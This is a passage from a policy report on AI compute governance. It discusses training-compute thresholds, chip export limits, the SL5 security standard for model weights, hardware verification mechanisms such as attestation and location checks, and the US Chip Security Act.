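The US limit on rented computing is a combined TPP of 12 million. Chips at that limit can perform 750,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits. At 40% of peak, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months at 16 bits or a little over six months at 8 bits. A Chinese company could therefore stay within the limit and still train a model that the EU presumes to pose a systemic risk.

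The computing used in the largest training runs has moved away from the thresholds even faster than chip performance has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

### A threshold for clusters

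An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 set reporting requirements for computing clusters as well as AI models. It covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order did not state which number format to use when counting operations, which can affect whether a cluster exceeds the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

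The order counted integer and floating-point operations without saying how many bits they should have. The smallest cluster it would cover is therefore:

| Format counted | H100s | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 5,700 |
| 4-bit | – | 2,900 |

The choice of format changes the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of two for H100s and almost nine for Rubin. "Theoretical maximum" suggests that the fastest format should count, in which case 40 Rubin racks would have been enough. A company that trains only in 16 bits could reasonably object that its cluster of 2,900 chips does about a ninth of the work that the threshold describes.

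TPP mostly avoids this problem because it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. At 16 bits, 10^20 operations per second equals a TPP of 1.6 billion, which is about 101,000 H100s or 11,400 Rubin GPUs. A TPP threshold would still favour some chips over others, but it would give only one result for each cluster.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of the falling cost of training a model to a given level of ability. The cost falls because operations become cheaper and because better training methods need fewer of them. More developers can then afford that level (the access effect), and each developer, including the richest, can build a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

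Suppose a certain ability costs $100 million to reach today and the cost halves every year. A developer with $10 million could afford it in about 3.3 years. By then, a developer with $1 billion could buy what would cost $10 billion today. The larger developer could still use a hundred times as much computing as the smaller one, and may have reached abilities that nobody had before.

If this is right, new dangers will usually appear first at a few large companies and spread to many others later. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers should test their models for new risks and share what they learn, and that governments should prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available. The delay is useful only if someone can build a defence during it. A bank, for example, could use the best models to find weaknesses in its software before criminals have equally good ones.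 But defenders' better models may offer little protection against some other dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon.

As operations get cheaper, more developers cross the law's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it covers a growing number of models that are far from the frontier, many of which may be harmless. The threshold can also miss some dangerous models, because better training methods reduce the operations needed for a given ability. If they halve that number every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP will take only 10^24 after 3.3 years.

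### Why keep a fixed number?

A fixed threshold is easy to apply. A developer can calculate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, and an exporter can calculate TPP from a datasheet. Tests of what a model can do cost more and come later, and their results are easier to dispute. Ansari also points out that large training runs need physical sites and a lot of power, which makes them easier to detect than data or algorithms.

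One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 export rule. The agency disagreed but simplified the rule's calculation anyway.

However, these numbers can be hard to check even when they are easy to calculate. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent way to verify them. A developer could also stay nominally below a threshold by dividing a training run among several providers, or by training a model on a larger model's answers. When export controls set a published limit, chip designers know exactly what they may build, as happened with the A800, H800 and H20.

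### Reviewing the number

The simplest remedy is to review thresholds at regular intervals. The Commission can already change the EU's threshold, but the Act has no formula or timetable for doing so. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising it to 10^26 and adding a periodic review. A single increase would not be enough, because if the compute used in leading training runs keeps doubling every six months, it will grow tenfold in 20 months and offset a tenfold rise in the threshold.

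The main objection to raising the threshold is that old abilities don't become safer when newer models surpass them. If 10^25 FLOP was enough to produce a dangerous model in 2024, it still is, and more people can now afford it. A higher threshold makes sense if experience has shown that models at the old level are mostly harmless, but it is harder to defend if the only reason is that there are now too many such models to supervise.

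Frequent changes are also costly for companies. The US government revised its chip controls in 2023, in 2025 and twice in 2026, at intervals of nine to 18 months, while a new chip takes years to design. Companies could plan more easily for reviews on fixed dates than for sudden changes like the one that stopped H20 sales, but fixed dates would also give buyers time to stockpile. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave stockpiling as a reason for not delaying its 2022 rule by six months.

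A formula that raised the export limit automatically would avoid repeated political decisions, but someone would have to choose the growth rate. If the limit of 4,800 had risen since 2022 by Epoch AI's 36% a year, it would be about 16,400 in 2026, just enough to exempt the H200. At the 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, it would be about 33,000. Both rates come from serious studies of chip speed, and a company would argue for whichever suited its products.

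### Relative thresholds

A relative threshold moves with the frontier. A law could cover, for example, every training run within a factor of ten of the largest so far, or the five developers with the most computing power. The number of supervised companies would stay manageable, and the rule would follow the performance effect without revision. The 2026 export rule already has one relative limit, since it caps a product's sales to China at half its sales in the United States.

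Such a threshold requires regulators, and developers planning smaller runs, to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A developer's duties could also disappear during training if a competitor finishes a much larger model. A law could reduce this uncertainty by requiring a number to be published once a year, though that would bring back some of the delay of a periodic review.

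A relative threshold also does not account for the access effect. A model that drops out of the leading group can be as dangerous as before and much cheaper to reproduce. A relative threshold for exports could do the opposite of what the government wants. In 2022 the limit of 4,800 was about 30% of the H100's TPP. If it had stayed at 30% of Nvidia's best chip, it would now be about 42,000, and Nvidia could sell the B200 to China without a licence.

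California's SB 53 combines a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that crosses the threshold with cheap future chips will have lighter obligations. This keeps the law from burdening more and more small developers, but they will also be supervised less just as the access effect gives them more powerful models.

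## Security measures that take years to build, 2024 to 2029

Changing what a chip or a building can do takes years, while a government can change a number in a rule within months. By the time the work is finished, companies may own several times as much computing power as when it began. This delay affects both the defences that would keep foreign spies from stealing AI models and the chip features that would let governments check where and how companies use their hardware.

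| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From one Nvidia data-centre generation or major upgrade to the next | 1–2 years |
| Building a chip factory | 2–4 years |
| From the first draft of the SL5 security standard to its target date | 2–3 years |
| US Chip Security Act, from its introduction to December 2026 | 19 months, and not yet law |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models | over 5 years |

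When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip was the A100. By August 2026, when the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models, Nvidia was about to ship Rubin in volume.

### Why designers have to settle security features early

A chip's design ends at tapeout, when the designer sends the final layout to the factory. Changing the circuits after that means making new masks and starting production again, so a security feature that needs its own circuits has to be in the design before tapeout.

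Manufacturers can update a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, after the chip has shipped, but no update can add secret keys that have to be fused onto the chip during manufacture. Nvidia fuses such keys onto each H100, and at start-up the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature, as Ansari describes. Without that check, an owner could load altered firmware that reported whatever the owner wanted.

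Buyers who want a new feature have to ask for it before the chip's architecture is settled. Nvidia plans Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. A circuit that is not yet in Rubin Ultra's design will almost certainly not be in that chip, and it may already be late for Feynman.

### Security level 5

The most demanding security proposal for AI developers is Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. SL5 security could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hacking organisations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with several years, up to $1 billion and knowledge well ahead of public research. The standard is a March 2026 draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors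 include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The weights most need protection, because anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The draft therefore cuts the whole development network off from the internet. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive weights on machines that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At an illustrative rate of 100 kilobytes per second, copying one terabyte would take 116 days, even if every other defence had failed.

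This first version of the standard concentrates on requirements that take a long time to prepare:

- **Buildings.** The protected areas follow US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with unbroken walls, interlocking double doors and shielding against radio leaks. Racks in the weight enclaves need shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of escaping signals to one ten-billionth.
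- **Chips.** Accelerators have to encrypt the data they exchange, keep the server's main processor out of their memory and resist physical tampering.
- **Staff.** Companies assign employees to five levels of vetting and monitoring. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people have to be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. One main purpose is to protect a company close to automating AI research, because other states would have strong reasons to steal its models. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Six months is enough time to change procedures, but not to build a shielded data centre or buy chips that haven't been designed yet. A developer that starts preparing in 2028 will have to use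 whatever buildings and chips exist by then.

This argument for starting now holds even without a firm forecast, because developers might need SL5 by 2028 and could not get it quickly. It is harder to say how much they should spend on preparations, since some would be wasted if the threat came later or took another form.

Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the server's CPU, so the accelerator cannot provide them on its own. Commercial security designs also generally do not cover physical attacks.

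The draft also conflicts with the growth of training runs. Companies may have to spread training across several sites because no single site can get enough electricity. But under SL5, any transfer out of an enclave that exceeds the bandwidth limit has to be made on encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

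### How a chip could help enforce a rule

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in a chip or its firmware that help verify or enforce a rule. They would let an outsider check or limit what the chip's owner does, whereas SL5 would protect the owner from outsiders.

Most of these measures build on **attestation**. When the chip starts, it records a digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with a secret key. A remote computer checks that the signature is valid and that the fingerprint matches the expected one. If both checks pass, the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The remote computer receives no information about the user's data.

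**Confidential computing** runs a program in a protected area where the owner of the machine can't see its data. Cloud customers use it to keep their data private from the cloud company. A regulator could use it to confirm a claim about a training run, such as how many operations it used, without seeing the model.

A **licence** would let a chip do only a certain amount of work before it needed a new one. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how the design could prevent three kinds of cheating:

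1. The issuer signs each licence, so owners cannot write their own.
2. Each licence has a higher number than the last, so the chip can reject one it has already used.
3. Each licence names one chip, so owners cannot copy it to others.

In a scheme from RAND that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence would fall back to 1% of its normal speed.

If a licence is based on how much work a chip does, the chip needs a meter. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, for a total of about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Adapting the counters that H100s already have for operations and data transfers would be cheaper, but engineers built those counters to find faults, and owners can access them through the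 firmware.

**Location checks** use the speed of light, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and Ansari explain. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. If the exchange takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

distance = speed of light × t / 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Malaysia, the chip cannot be in China. A slow network can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a late reply does not prove that anyone has moved it. To fake a fast reply, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret key to a machine near the server.

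Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports, at third hand, a Georgetown University estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart but not neighbouring data centres. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

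### Twenty mechanisms by readiness

Many of the necessary security features already exist. According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that its data-centre chips are uncompromised. It is harder to make such features withstand tampering by an owner who has the chip in a laboratory. The report estimates that leading chip companies could do this in 18 months to four years.

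Ansari adds four years to this for the new chips to spread widely enough, which is also an estimate by Aarne and colleagues, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If companies had started when the CNAS report appeared in January 2024, they would finish between mid-2029 and early 2032. If they start in January 2027, they will finish between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Ansari's own review rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because an easy version exists alongside a harder one:

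| Readiness | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Engineering work, but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a company trained a model, off-switches |
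| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Approval of training runs by several governments, built-in limits on links between chips |

Eight of the 20 mechanisms are usable now in at least one version, and none of the eight needs a new chip feature. A regulator with cooperative companies could therefore do a good deal with billing records, electricity meters and inspectors. A treaty between rival countries would depend more on mechanisms at the third level, because neither side could rely on the other's records.

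The ratings may be somewhat pessimistic. They are based on published work, and chip companies may have unpublished designs that are further along. Ansari also chose the lower rating where sources disagreed.

### Testing the four-year estimate

How long a new feature takes to spread depends on how fast the world adds chips. If total computing capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the capacity that existed t years ago is g^(−t) of today's. The share that companies have added since then is

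share = 1 − g^(−t)

If every new chip had the feature from a certain day, and owners kept all their old chips, this would be the share of capacity with the feature after t years:

| Growth factor per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (world capacity, average since 2022) | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 2.6 (world capacity, year to November 2026) | 62% | 85% | 98% |
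| 2.0 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 1.3 (flat spending, better chips only) | 23% | 41% | 65% |

At the average pace since 2022, the feature would reach 90% of capacity in less than two years. Four years therefore looks too long for 90% but about right for 99%. If 90% is enough, chip development and political decisions would account for most of the delay. If the spread took two years instead of four, a programme that started in January 2027 would reach 90% between mid-2030 and early 2033, still after the SL5 target date.

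The calculation assumes that all designers take part and switch at once. Nvidia switches quickly, with Blackwell going from about a third of its data-centre revenue to nearly 70% of its computing revenue in a single quarter. But Nvidia accounts for only a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power. If Nvidia alone added a feature and its share stayed the same, coverage would still be below 60% after two years, even at the fastest rate in the table.

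Coverage also grows more slowly when measured in chips rather than computing power. The number of chips Nvidia sold grew by a factor of 1.66 a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, 40% of the chips would be new after one year and 64% after two. Counting chips is more useful for customs officers, who have to find each smuggled chip regardless of its speed.

Even a small remaining share of older chips can provide a lot of computing power. Companies had bought roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2026. After two years of growth at 3.3 times a year, these would make up only 9% of the total, but most would still be working. One per cent of them, or 400,000, could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, which is twelve times the threshold in California's AI law.

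This is why people who accept the same arithmetic can disagree about old chips. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that rules mainly need to govern new computing power as it enters use, and compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol. O'Gara and colleagues stress that the pool of chips without mechanisms keeps growing until chips with them arrive. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a year's delay makes that pool more than three times as large, though it doesn't change the percentages in the table.

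Gomes's comparison works best for harms that add up, as lead pollution does. If most chips report their location, smuggling becomes harder even if some chips do not. The comparison works less well for a ban on dangerous training runs, because a single run on old chips could break the ban. A treaty banning such runs would also need to require registration or inspection of old chips. O'Gara and colleagues therefore particularly value mechanisms that owners can add to existing hardware.

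Growth may also slow. In the last row of the table, companies spend the same amount every year and gain only from better chips, and protected chips make up less than two thirds of capacity after four years. With slower growth, regulators would have fewer unprotected chips to deal with, but those chips would matter for longer.

Fast growth also spreads mistakes. Intel's SGX, a protected area in its processors, has suffered a series of attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. If researchers found a similar flaw in an AI chip feature two years after its introduction, up to 91% of the world's capacity might have it. Firmware updates can repair some flaws, but others require new chips, and the years-long rollout would have to start again.

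### Confidential computing from Hopper to Rubin

The H100 has a protected area on the accelerator, signed firmware and attestation. Engineers have used an H100 to demonstrate location checks. But according to the work that Ansari cites, its confidential computing did not support jobs that ran across several GPUs. A company could use confidential computing to verify a small test, but not a training run on thousands of chips.

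Those sources predate the current hardware, and Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would remove the limit. The company has since advertised encrypted links between GPUs for Blackwell and confidential computing across a whole rack for Vera Rubin. Nvidia designed these features for customers who want to protect their data, so the features alone do not prevent an owner from tampering with a chip.

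Nvidia introduced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The owner installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud. On newer chips, the program also collects signed measurements of the firmware. Once a day or on request, another Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

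Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but supports attestation only on the last two. Owners of the 4 million Hopper chips that Nvidia had sold outside China by late 2025 can therefore use the service to monitor their chips, but not to prove that the firmware is intact.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) notes that the service is free and is supposed to help customers prove the identity and location of their chips when US officials carry out audits. Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations. It also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery, but has disclosed no penalties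 for customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 would be about 1.4% of that total. This small share is probably the best evidence against relying on the turnover calculation alone. New hardware can spread in two years, but owners may not use its security features unless they benefit from doing so or are required to.

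A smuggler can also leave the program uninstalled. The new requirement could still help, because Nvidia or the government could send an inspector wherever a report is missing. The requirement would not show who is renting a chip remotely, which the November 2026 export rule is meant to control.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they learned somebody had diverted or tampered with their chips.

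Six months is too short to design a new chip. The bill avoids this problem by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" (quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). That probably means software that uses the keys already on the chips. The Commerce and Defense Departments would study stronger mechanisms in the first year, then review the available technology annually for three years and decide whether to require more.

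The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed the act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to people who spoke to Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

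Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or "inventory monitoring", which may give companies an easier way to comply. If Cotton's bill becomes law at the end of December 2026 with its original deadline, the requirement will take effect around the end of June 2027, more than two years after he introduced the bill.

### Privacy, tampering, cost and lost sales

**Privacy.** Companies worry that a chip that reports to outsiders could leak trade secrets or give hackers a way in. O'Gara and colleagues add that governments could misuse the information for surveillance or to restrict legitimate work. CNAS argues that the mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, because the owner can prove a specific claim without revealing anything else.

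Simple checks can disclose little. A location test reveals roughly where a chip is, and attestation reveals which firmware it runs. Proving that a training run avoided certain data or methods is harder to do without revealing how the run worked. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, so governments would have to decide how much of each they want.

**Tampering.** Most commercial chip security protects the owner from other people, but here the owner may be the attacker, with unlimited time and physical access. Ansari considers three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly attack the software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can make that difficult. Well-funded criminal groups could measure a chip's power use to extract its keys. Governments could open the chip and alter its circuits with an ion beam.

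Attacks on individual chips are slow, however, and a large training run needs thousands of chips. Ansari therefore considers perfect protection unnecessary. Protection need only make cheating cost more than compliance for most owners and ensure that a government's tampering leaves traces for an inspector to find. Nuclear safeguards work similarly, relying on seals and visits by inspectors. Tamper evidence helps only where inspectors can get in, so it would do little about chips already smuggled into China. Secretly altering the design or production process would also spare attackers from working chip by chip, because a single change would affect every chip in a production run.

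The extra silicon these mechanisms need is cheap, but sealed enclosures may be expensive because they have to let out the heat of a chip that can draw 2,300 watts, and they make repairs harder. False alarms could also be expensive, since an enclosure may erase keys or shut the chip down when it detects tampering. If each chip averaged one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have almost three a day. O'Gara and colleagues think the costs may be worth paying, but expect buyers to accept the mechanisms only if they are very reliable.

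Chipmakers could lose sales, because foreign customers may not want chips that the United States can track or even switch off. CNAS argues that such features could instead increase sales, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to ban exports to whole countries. It proposes that the Commerce Department promise companies access to certain markets if they build the features.

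Congress has not offered that bargain so far. The same defence bill is set to include the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chip companies would gain little in China from adding the features, though they might avoid new restrictions on sales to countries such as Malaysia.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens that objection, at least for customers who cooperate. The concern about foreign trust is more serious, especially for off-switches. Ansari reports proposals that would require several governments to consent before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

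Lost sales could also weaken the mechanisms, which depend on a few companies in the United States and allied countries making nearly all the advanced chips. If distrust drives buyers to other suppliers, or if China learns to make comparable chips in large numbers, fewer of the world's chips will have the features. Ansari warns that this could happen in about the time it would take to develop the features.
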